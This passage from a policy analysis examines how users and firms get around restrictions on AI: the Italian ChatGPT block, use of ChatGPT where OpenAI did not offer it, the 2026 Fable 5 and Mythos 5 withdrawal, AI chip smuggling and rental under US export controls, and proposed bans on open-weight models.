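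When Italians reached ChatGPT through a VPN, OpenAI still received the text of their conversations. The authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and that harm was probably much the same wherever the user appeared to be. But the block also put pressure on OpenAI. The company responded to the privacy concerns, and the authority lifted the block in late April. For a regulator that wants a provider to change its behaviour, four weeks of some people getting around a block may be a small drawback.

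### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used this pattern to estimate how many scientists used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the classifier on two sets of preprints (papers posted online before publication), one covering biology and medicine and the other mainly computing, mathematics and physics.

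By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Baidu's Ernie Bot, which Bao and colleagues describe as China's first major legal chatbot, opened to the general public only at the end of that month. They conclude that the restriction was ineffective.

The classifier seems fairly reliable at the task it was trained for. In biology and medicine, it wrongly flagged 2.1% of human abstracts and missed 3.7% of AI-polished ones. In the other fields, the rates were 3.9% and 7.3%. Correcting for these errors changes the August figures to about 21% for China and 8–10% for countries with access, so random mistakes do not explain the gap. The classifier also flagged nearly all of 70 abstracts whose authors had declared their use of AI, while the commercial detectors GPTZero and ZeroGPT flagged fewer than a quarter.

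AI detectors can be biased against people writing in a second language, which would be a serious problem here. Bao and colleagues checked how often the classifier flagged papers released before ChatGPT. In biology and medicine, it flagged 2.4% of papers from restricted countries and 2.0% from other countries. In the second set, it flagged 2.8% from restricted countries and 4.5% from other countries, so the bias there, if anything, made use in restricted countries look lower.

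However, the classifier detects a style of writing, which leaves two larger doubts. Scientists in Britain may have used ChatGPT to write code while scientists in China used it to rewrite abstracts in English, and the classifier would detect only the second use. It may also have detected text from other language models. Some Chinese users had access to Ernie Bot by invitation from March 2023, and a model trained on ChatGPT's output could well have picked up its vocabulary.

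The cleanest evidence comes from the first ten weeks, before ChatGPT had major public rivals. Restricted and unrestricted countries did not differ significantly in that period. This is weak evidence that the restriction failed, because it could have stopped almost all use in those weeks without the study detecting it. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged only about 3% of papers, hardly more than before ChatGPT existed, so actual use was around 1%. The margin of error on the difference between countries was nearly 2 percentage points either way.

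The significant results come from a longer period that runs to March 2024, when papers from restricted countries were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be flagged in biology and medicine and 2.2 points more likely in other fields. But seven of those months fall after Ernie Bot opened to the public, so some of the flagged papers may have involved legal Chinese chatbots. The August 2023 comparison avoids most of this problem.

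The restriction may still have reduced use, because Chinese scientists are under pressure to publish in English and may have wanted ChatGPT more than others did. If 40% would have used it without the restriction and 21% did, the restriction prevented nearly half of the use, even though the Chinese rate was still twice that of countries with access. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found no sign that restrictions reduced use. However, China produced more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries, so this is largely a comparison of China with a few neighbours. Differences in pay, promotion rules or enthusiasm for AI could explain the result.

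The study is still good evidence that many scientists used a service that was officially unavailable to them. Scientists are probably an extreme case, because they are technically skilled and gain a lot from better English. The paper's review of research on digital piracy suggests that restrictions may deter casual users more than professionals.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had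 sent the order.

The order used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models online. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

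OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, has some of the best data on what customers did in the meantime. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 6%, from 6.0 trillion tokens in the week Fable 5 was released to 5.7 trillion the following week, but was still well above the 4.6 trillion of the week before the release. Its share of traffic fell more sharply, from 20.7% to 17.7%, because total traffic grew from about 29 trillion to 32 trillion tokens. Most of these OpenRouter customers had apparently gone back to Anthropic's older models or had never left them.

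Chinese open-weight models gained share that month, and the withdrawal probably contributed. Kilo's blog post *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that one of these models, MiniMax M3, had become Kilo's third most popular model on OpenRouter since the news broke. The post does not give the model's earlier rank, and Kilo, which sells coding tools, had an interest in promoting alternatives. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, took 4.7% of OpenRouter's traffic in the week after the withdrawal, but it had only just been released. The longer trend matters more, because Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts Chinese open-source developers at over half of OpenRouter's usage by June 2026, up from about 2% in mid-2025, and most of that rise must have come before the order.

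A request to MiniMax M3 through OpenRouter goes to a company that hosts the model and can keep records, so this traffic was not hidden in the way that use of a downloaded model is. The figures do not include use of models on people's own machines. OpenRouter's customers are also developers who already switch easily between models, so they may not resemble the rest of Anthropic's customers. Revenue gives a rough check on this. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and has since rebounded.

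The displacement rate here depends heavily on which services count as monitored. Suppose that of every 100 requests people would have sent to Fable 5, they sent 85 to other American hosted models and 5 to downloaded ones, and dropped the remaining 10. If only Fable 5 counts as monitored, monitored use falls by 100 and the rate is 5%. If every American hosted model counts, monitored use falls by only 15 and the rate is 33%. The number of hidden requests is 5 in both cases, which is a reason to report it alongside the rate.

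A request to a weaker model may also do less harm, even if nobody sees it. In the earlier harm formula, k could then be below 1, and withdrawing the strongest model would help even if everyone moved to a downloaded one. The government reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order removed Fable 5's refusals and records, but people could still find the vulnerabilities with other models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not weigh the two sides.

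### Resold access

Some people who cannot get an account from a provider buy access from someone who has one. Bao and colleagues mention a trade in approved accounts that developed soon after ChatGPT's launch, though they did not measure it. In July 2024, OpenAI tightened its restrictions after repeatedly detecting traffic from China, one of the blocked countries.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which other software sends requests to a model.) The NCSC did not say how much of the activity involved resold access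 and how much involved open models. The breakdown matters because a provider can close a reseller's account but cannot recall a model that has been downloaded.

When access is resold, providers face much the same problem that Nigerian banks faced with P2P trading. They still have records, but the name on the account is not the name of the person using it, and one account may carry many people's requests. Closing an account to stop a criminal can therefore also cut off a student.

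Unlike the Italian programmers or the Chinese scientists, many of the attackers the NCSC describes would have had trouble using a hosted model openly even without a ban, because safeguards would block their requests or the provider would close their accounts. Some displacement of this kind therefore occurs wherever providers monitor their users, and it belongs in U*, the hidden activity that would occur without a ban.

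The target of a cyberattack can also see at least part of it, whereas a hidden crypto trade has no victim to report it unless somebody cheats. The NCSC says the current tools are easy for a targeted organisation to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. Nearly everything it had seen could have been prevented by ordinary good security.

### Why moving is easier than in crypto

Replacing a blocked AI model is easier than replacing a crypto exchange, because the user needs only another model, while a trader who left an exchange had to find a stranger to trust with money. A chatbot also works equally well however many others use it, but crypto markets get worse as people leave, as India's did when its market makers stopped trading. Finally, crypto users usually have to go back to a bank to turn their coins into money, which gives the authorities a second chance to notice them. AI users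 have no such step because they already have what they wanted when the answer arrives.

These differences make it easier to get round a block on AI, but they don't necessarily make hidden use more common. Most people who lost Fable 5 could legally use another good model, so they had little reason to look for a reseller or buy a machine that could run a large model. A Nigerian saver whose bank refused to deal with exchanges had no equally convenient legal alternative. Easy switching probably increases the share of activity that continues after a block, while good legal substitutes reduce the share of that activity that moves to hidden channels.

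The blocks were also short or partial. Italy's lasted four weeks and Anthropic's withdrawal less than three weeks, whereas Nigeria's bank ban lasted almost three years. Few people will change their habits over a service they expect to get back within a month. China's restriction has lasted much longer, but the government allowed domestic chatbots, which its regulators can supervise, in place of the foreign ones. It has offered crypto traders no comparable legal alternative. The Chinese public went without a major legal chatbot for only about nine months after ChatGPT's launch, when most people had barely begun to use chatbots.

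## Restricting AI chips and computing power

A limit on computing power takes effect earlier than a block on a hosted model, because it keeps developers from getting the machines they need to train or run a model. The main example is the US government's attempt since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. Unlike with the crypto bans, the buyers answer to a different government from the one that made the rule. Smugglers have replaced some of the chips that Chinese companies could not buy. The companies have probably replaced more by renting chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026.

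### From the chip designer to rented time

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs them but doesn't make them. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes them in Taiwan with equipment from a handful of suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, and data centres install the servers by the thousand. A data centre's owner can use the chips or rent them out. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry.)

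The US can regulate a factory in Taiwan because US rules cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Only a few companies design and make advanced chips, but many more resell, install and rent them out, so supervision gets harder further down the supply chain. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the newest rule, which requires data centres, factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers.

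| Stage | Who controls it | What US rules require in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and a few others | A licence to sell advanced chips to China |
| Manufacturing | Mainly TSMC | Checks on the companies ordering chips, including who owns them |
| Sale and shipping | Server makers and distributors | A licence for China and for five countries where the US sees a high risk of diversion |
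| Data centre | Cloud companies and other owners | A licence for chips that will provide significant compute to Chinese companies |
| Rented time | The data centre's operator | Checks on who owns or controls the customer |

### The rules in late 2026

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips above certain speeds. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the Commerce Department restricted those too, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, which made it better suited to running models than to training them.

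In January 2026 the US loosened its rule on selling the H200 chip to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application instead of normally refusing. The conditions would make this an unusually well-monitored channel. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The seller has to give the government a list of remote users in China and seven other places. Sales to China also cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users.

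Few H200s have reached mainland China this way, largely because Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In July, a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each apparently had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

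Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. If a chip costs about $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

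The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented compute. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that since 2009 the Commerce Department had not treated providing computing power over the internet as an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which the department confirmed that the company's foreign subsidiaries also needed a licence to buy them.

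Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

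### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The forecast was probably several times too low, though the low end of the 2025 range is consistent with it.

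Chip counts can mislead because newer chips are much faster, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed estimate, puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their combined speed tripled. ChinaTalk's median estimate for the same period is 452,000 H100-equivalents.

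The first of Epoch AI's two methods starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or ended up in China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of them. American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but explicitly place only $510 million of it in China in their indictment. In the other case, Bloomberg reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

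Epoch then estimates how much smuggling has gone undetected. It assumes that investigators and reporters have found about 25% of the total, a figure it bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Before any discount for false allegations, if the 282,000 detected H100-equivalents were 80% of the total, the total would be about 350,000; if they were 10%, it would be 2.8 million.

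The second method is based on sales inside China. Epoch multiplies an estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a known seller. For 2025, it assumes 20 to 200 sellers, each selling from about 200 to well over 10,000 chips a year. The median estimate from this method is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first.

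The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but the combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, so its lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either one (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging reduces the uncertainty this much only if the two methods make unrelated errors, but they share some cases.

Trade statistics provide a partial check, as they did for mining machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the difference may not all be smuggling.

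### A rough displacement rate

Smuggling may have brought China about as much computing power as legal trade did in 2024, though it seems to have involved far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips that year, seven times the CNAS median estimate for smuggling. But if all the legal chips had been H20s, they would have amounted to only about 150,000 H100-equivalents, and the smuggled chips were mostly much faster models.

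ChinaTalk estimates that China legally imported 460,000 H100-equivalents over the whole period to the end of 2025. To calculate a displacement rate, we also need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought legally without the controls. In the table, we assume that China would have bought 10%, 15% or 20% of the world's total, which was about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and that nobody would have smuggled chips that were legal to buy.

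| Legal imports without controls | Rate at Epoch's low estimate | Rate at its median | Rate at its high estimate | Median, counting rented chips too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 19% | 43% | 104% | 109% |
| 3 million | 11% | 26% | 63% | 66% |
| 4 million | 8% | 19% | 45% | 48% |

The last column adds ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies were renting about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad. This overstates displacement, because the companies would have rented some foreign compute even without controls. Whether rented chips belong in the column depends on what the authorities can see. Data centres know their customers and keep records, but before the November rule they usually did not have to identify those customers to the US government.

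In a shorter episode, the US stopped sales of the H20 to China from April to July 2025, but much of the smuggling in those months would probably have happened anyway. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips in that period, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had been averaging about 45,000 a quarter. But Epoch also estimates that smugglers brought in about 52,000 in the last quarter of 2024, before the H20 ban began, so the similar totals don't show that smuggling replaced the lost legal sales.

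### Renting, domestic chips and efficiency

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models, which are among China's best, mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they mostly prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. If so, they chose a channel less visible to it, even though both were legal.

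The delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to large training runs on rented chips, although ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that such chips are much use for this. During training, the chips need fast connections to each other, but a developer in Beijing can send instructions to a cluster in Malaysia without slowing it down much. China's restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

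Chinese companies can also buy domestic chips. ChinaTalk counts about 904,000 H100-equivalents of these, more than three-quarters of them from Huawei, though it is unclear whether they perform as well as their specifications suggest. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. US controls did not cause all of the shift to domestic chips, because China is limiting imports of H200 chips that the US has approved.

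ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting imports, smuggling, domestic production and renting. A second estimate in the article, based on how much compute China's AI companies would need, is nearly the same, but the analyst who made it describes his method as the less precise of the two. On these figures, smuggled chips make up roughly 15–20% of the total. If Epoch's higher median is right, they make up about a third of the chips inside China.

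Better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and the model rivalled much more expensive American ones. The controls still put Chinese developers at a disadvantage, because companies with more chips can use the same methods. DeepSeek's chief executive has called the controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter controls.

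### How far the mining comparison holds

Like mining machines, AI chips need electricity and cooling, and they cross borders in shipping containers. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, a training cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts. That is about as much as 47 of the thousand-machine mining sites described earlier, and the local power company would almost certainly notice it.

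However, finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. Some Chinese miners posed as cloud companies, and a forbidden training run would already be in a real data centre, among many similar ones. National electricity statistics would not help either, because all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents running day and night would use less than 0.1% of the electricity that China consumed in 2021.

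China could also order power companies to cut miners off. US officials have no such power over AI companies in China, and Epoch notes that selling these chips is not illegal there. China's experience with mining is therefore a better guide to domestic limits, or to limits that several governments enforce together, than to export controls.

Export controls have an advantage over the mining ban because they restrict the supply of new machines. Chinese miners could still buy mining machines after the ban, but an AI company that loses access to TSMC's chips has fewer alternatives, and its existing chips become less competitive each year. Komaromi and colleagues could track mining machines through customs records because a few producers dominate that market, and the market for AI chips is at least as concentrated.

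### Training across distant sites

The biggest technical difference is that cryptocurrency miners can scatter their machines, while the chips in an AI training run have to keep exchanging data. In typical training, each chip processes part of the data and works out how the model's weights should change. All the chips then combine their results before the next step. Over ordinary internet connections, they would spend most of their time waiting for each other's results.

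Researchers have found ways to reduce this communication. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team presented DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the groups combine their changes. In experiments with eight groups, it worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents. Those servers held about 112 chips, and leading developers were already using clusters over a hundred times as large.

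INTELLECT-1 is two years old, so it is a lower bound on what is possible in 2026, and researchers have probably gone well beyond it. Going from a hundred chips to tens of thousands over slow connections would still be a big step. A much larger model's weights take longer to exchange, every site needs enough memory to hold a copy, and each added group tends to help less. Large companies can avoid some of these problems by linking their own data centres with dedicated cables, as Google did for an early Gemini model, but such sites are large and easy to find.

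The November rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A training run split between several big sites would probably exceed the threshold even if no single site did. It is less clear whether the definition covers independent operators whose machines exchange data only occasionally, as in DiLoCo.

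### Keeping compute visible

ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks do, because nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. All four big American cloud providers declined to give ChinaTalk a figure. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

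Identity checks raise privacy concerns, and ChinaTalk accepts that the government should get the information it needs without intruding on customers' privacy or exposing cloud companies to excessive liability. The checks also show who is renting chips but not what they are computing, and a reseller can hide the real user from the data centre, as happens with hosted models. If the checks become too burdensome, customers may move to operators who don't use American chips. At present, this would usually mean accepting fewer or slower chips, so the risk is smaller than it was for the Indian crypto exchanges.

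Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a built-in way to verify their location. The Center for AI Safety supports it. Officials could then look for missing chips directly instead of guessing how many cases they had failed to detect, which is the weakness in Epoch's estimates. In its case for the act, the Center overstates China's dependence on foreign chips. It says they provide over 90% of the country's compute, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about two-thirds.

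BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* expects the industry to resist location checks on chips because of their cost and complexity. The checks also don't reveal who is using a chip remotely, and older chips may lack the feature. Foreign buyers may worry that a chip that reports its location could report other things, which would give them another reason to choose Huawei.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US certify chip distributors, require exporters to use approved shipping companies and replace paper documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would probably make legitimate sales slower and more expensive, particularly for small buyers. They would also be less effective if the people diverting chips worked for an approved company, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

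### Large runs, small runs and everyday use

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining suggests that a government could stop most large AI training runs on its own territory. At the low point in 2021, at least four-fifths of China's mining capacity was switched off or being moved, and the mining that later continued in secret relied mainly on small sites. A training run that needs 100,000 closely linked chips cannot easily be spread across such sites. Developers would probably evade the limit mainly by training in countries without it, as miners did when they moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, and Chinese AI companies have already shown that they can train abroad. A government could also hide its own project far more easily than a private company could.

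Small training runs are more like mining. A thousand H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts, half as much as a thousand-machine mine, and could fit inside an ordinary data centre. An estimated 46–66% of the lost mining activity reappeared in hidden sites within about seven months. The rate for small training runs might be lower, because a thousand chips at $25,000 each cost $25 million, a lot to lose in a raid, and few people know how to use them well. But a training run can finish in weeks and produce a model that its owner can copy, whereas a hidden mine earns money only while it is running.

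Everyday use of AI would be the hardest to limit by restricting chips. Requests to a model don't depend on each other, so an operator can spread them over many small sites, much as miners did. A single server with eight H100s would draw about 11 kilowatts, less than four of the mining machines in the earlier example. The smallest practical site depends on the hardware a large open model needs, but it is far smaller than a training cluster. Many users wouldn't need hidden chips, since they could send requests to a data centre in another country.

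As chips get faster and training methods improve, developers will be able to match today's leading models with fewer machines. The November threshold is already equivalent to about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, compared with 760 H200s. A fixed limit on processing power would therefore permit more capable models each year. Lowering the limit to prevent this would extend it to smaller and smaller sites, which were the hardest to find under the mining ban.

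## Banning open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models and cost much less to use. Eleven days later Moonshot published the weights, so anyone can now keep a copy. US officials had already threatened to restrict Chinese models, and most of the American AI industry objected. The two sides often meant different measures. A government can forbid people to publish a model, host it for others, use it in a business or possess it, and these bans would hide very different amounts of activity.

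### Kimi K3 and the American response

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings put K3 between first and third in the world. US officials said Moonshot achieved this partly by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the specific charge that K3 was trained on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5 technically weak. The dates support this, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, counting the time before and after its withdrawal in June. Moonshot may still have used the output of older American models.

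Officials considered keeping Chinese models out of government systems, making companies disclose that they use them, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters. They also considered declaring a national emergency and restricting dealings with the developers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table".

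The Entity List names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with certain American goods and technology without a licence. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs in 2025, according to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips, but an American company that downloads K3 is not supplying Moonshot with anything. Sanctions would go further by stopping Americans from paying Moonshot for access to the model, but they might not cover free downloads. The emergency-powers law exempts "information or informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would include model weights in that category.

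Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models, and 179 companies signed. OpenAI and Google joined within days (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The letter eventually had more than 250 signatories, who argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and contribute to security (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). They asked for targeted measures against genuine risks. They also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and many of the other companies build products on the models.

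Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered his critics on 27 July, in a post that Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026) describes as a clarification. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wants the US to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick was not persuaded, and in his headline he accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and it would gain if cheap Chinese competitors disappeared.

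Chinese models remained in use despite the threats. In late October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* still described Chinese labs as the global default for open weights.

### Four kinds of ban

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models. The answer depends on who would have to obey it.

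| Ban on | Who must comply | What the authorities can see | Where activity would probably go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Developers, and websites that distribute model files | Nearly every release by a known developer | Developers and websites abroad |
| Hosting | Cloud companies and others that run models for customers | Any service that advertises the model | Permitted models, foreign hosts and private machines |
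| Business use | All companies, or only those that sell to the government | Contracts, audits and complaints from staff | Permitted models, and products that conceal which model they contain |
| Possession | Everyone who has a copy | Almost nothing, unless police search devices | Nowhere, since people can keep using the copy they have |

An American ban on publishing open-weight models would bind American developers such as Nvidia and Google but not China's Moonshot. The most capable open models are Chinese, so the ban would mainly remove weaker ones. Washington could also order Hugging Face, an American model-sharing website, to take down Chinese models, but people could still download them from websites in China. The ban would be far more effective if Beijing imposed one too. Uren reports that China was considering export limits on new open-weight models, and he doubts that its government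 will keep allowing the release of ever more powerful models.

A hosting ban most resembles the bank bans in Nigeria and India, because it cuts off the businesses that connect most users to an activity that stays legal. Those businesses also keep records of it. Suppose a hospital sends requests to K3 through an American cloud service, which can log them. After a hosting ban, the hospital could rent chips from the same company and run its own copy of K3. The cloud company would still know that the hospital was renting chips, but it would no longer see the requests.

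Large companies would mostly obey a ban on business use, because they have compliance departments and a lot to lose. Smaller ones might not know that the rule applied to them. A software firm can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside a coding tool, and its customers may never learn where the model came from. A disclosure requirement would help with firms that answer honestly. The podcast AI Security Ops uses "soft ban" to mean a combination of procurement rules and hosting restrictions, which could push out Chinese models without a law against them.

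Bans on possession are the hardest for governments to enforce. Algeria has made it a crime to own crypto, but owners usually want to spend or sell their coins eventually, which requires another person. The owner of a model file, however, can use it for years without contacting anyone.

The displacement rate doesn't help judge a ban on possessing open-weight models. Suppose 30 people run a model privately and a ban persuades 20 of them to delete it. Nobody was monitoring these people, so the fall in monitored use, which is the rate's denominator, is zero. The fall in hidden use, from 30 people to 10, is the useful measure. But a ban could also give people who used to discuss their work openly a reason to stop. For example, a researcher who found a dangerous flaw in K3 would have to admit to a crime to report it.

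### The case for banning hosting and business use

Supporters of a narrower ban can argue that it would work even if downloads continued. Most people will never run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own machines, so most American use would end if the big cloud companies and corporate customers stopped using it. China's closure of crypto exchanges supports this, because it ended a mass market without stopping private trade. Unlike Chinese crypto traders, businesses would also have good legal alternatives.

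Whether this counts as success depends on the ban's purpose. If Washington wants to protect American companies from what it considers theft, or to make the economy less dependent on a foreign supplier, the volume of business use is the right measure and some leakage hardly matters. But that volume doesn't show whether the ban keeps capable models away from criminals. Amodei makes this objection in his post, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

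Suppose, as an invented example, that businesses make 980 of every 1,000 requests to K3 and criminals make the other 20. If a ban ended 95% of business use and no criminal use, 69 requests would remain. Total use would have fallen by 93%, but criminals would be doing as much damage as before.

A ban might reduce harm indirectly if it cut Moonshot's revenue and left the company less to spend on its next model. A ban on buying access from Moonshot would probably do this more than a ban on American hosts, which may pay Moonshot little or nothing for a freely published file. American revenue is also only part of Chinese developers' income.

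The lower price of open-weight models would give companies a reason to evade a ban. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compares costs on hacking tasks that both an open and a closed model could solve every time. Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 costs $15.17 per task, and the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 costs $6.12. The difference is much greater for an older pair, with Opus 4.5 at $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices for one kind of work, so other customers may save more or less. Frequent crypto traders in India left domestic exchanges over a 1% deduction. A firm that spends heavily on AI would have a much stronger financial motive, though it would also have more to lose if an auditor caught it.

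### What defenders and researchers would lose

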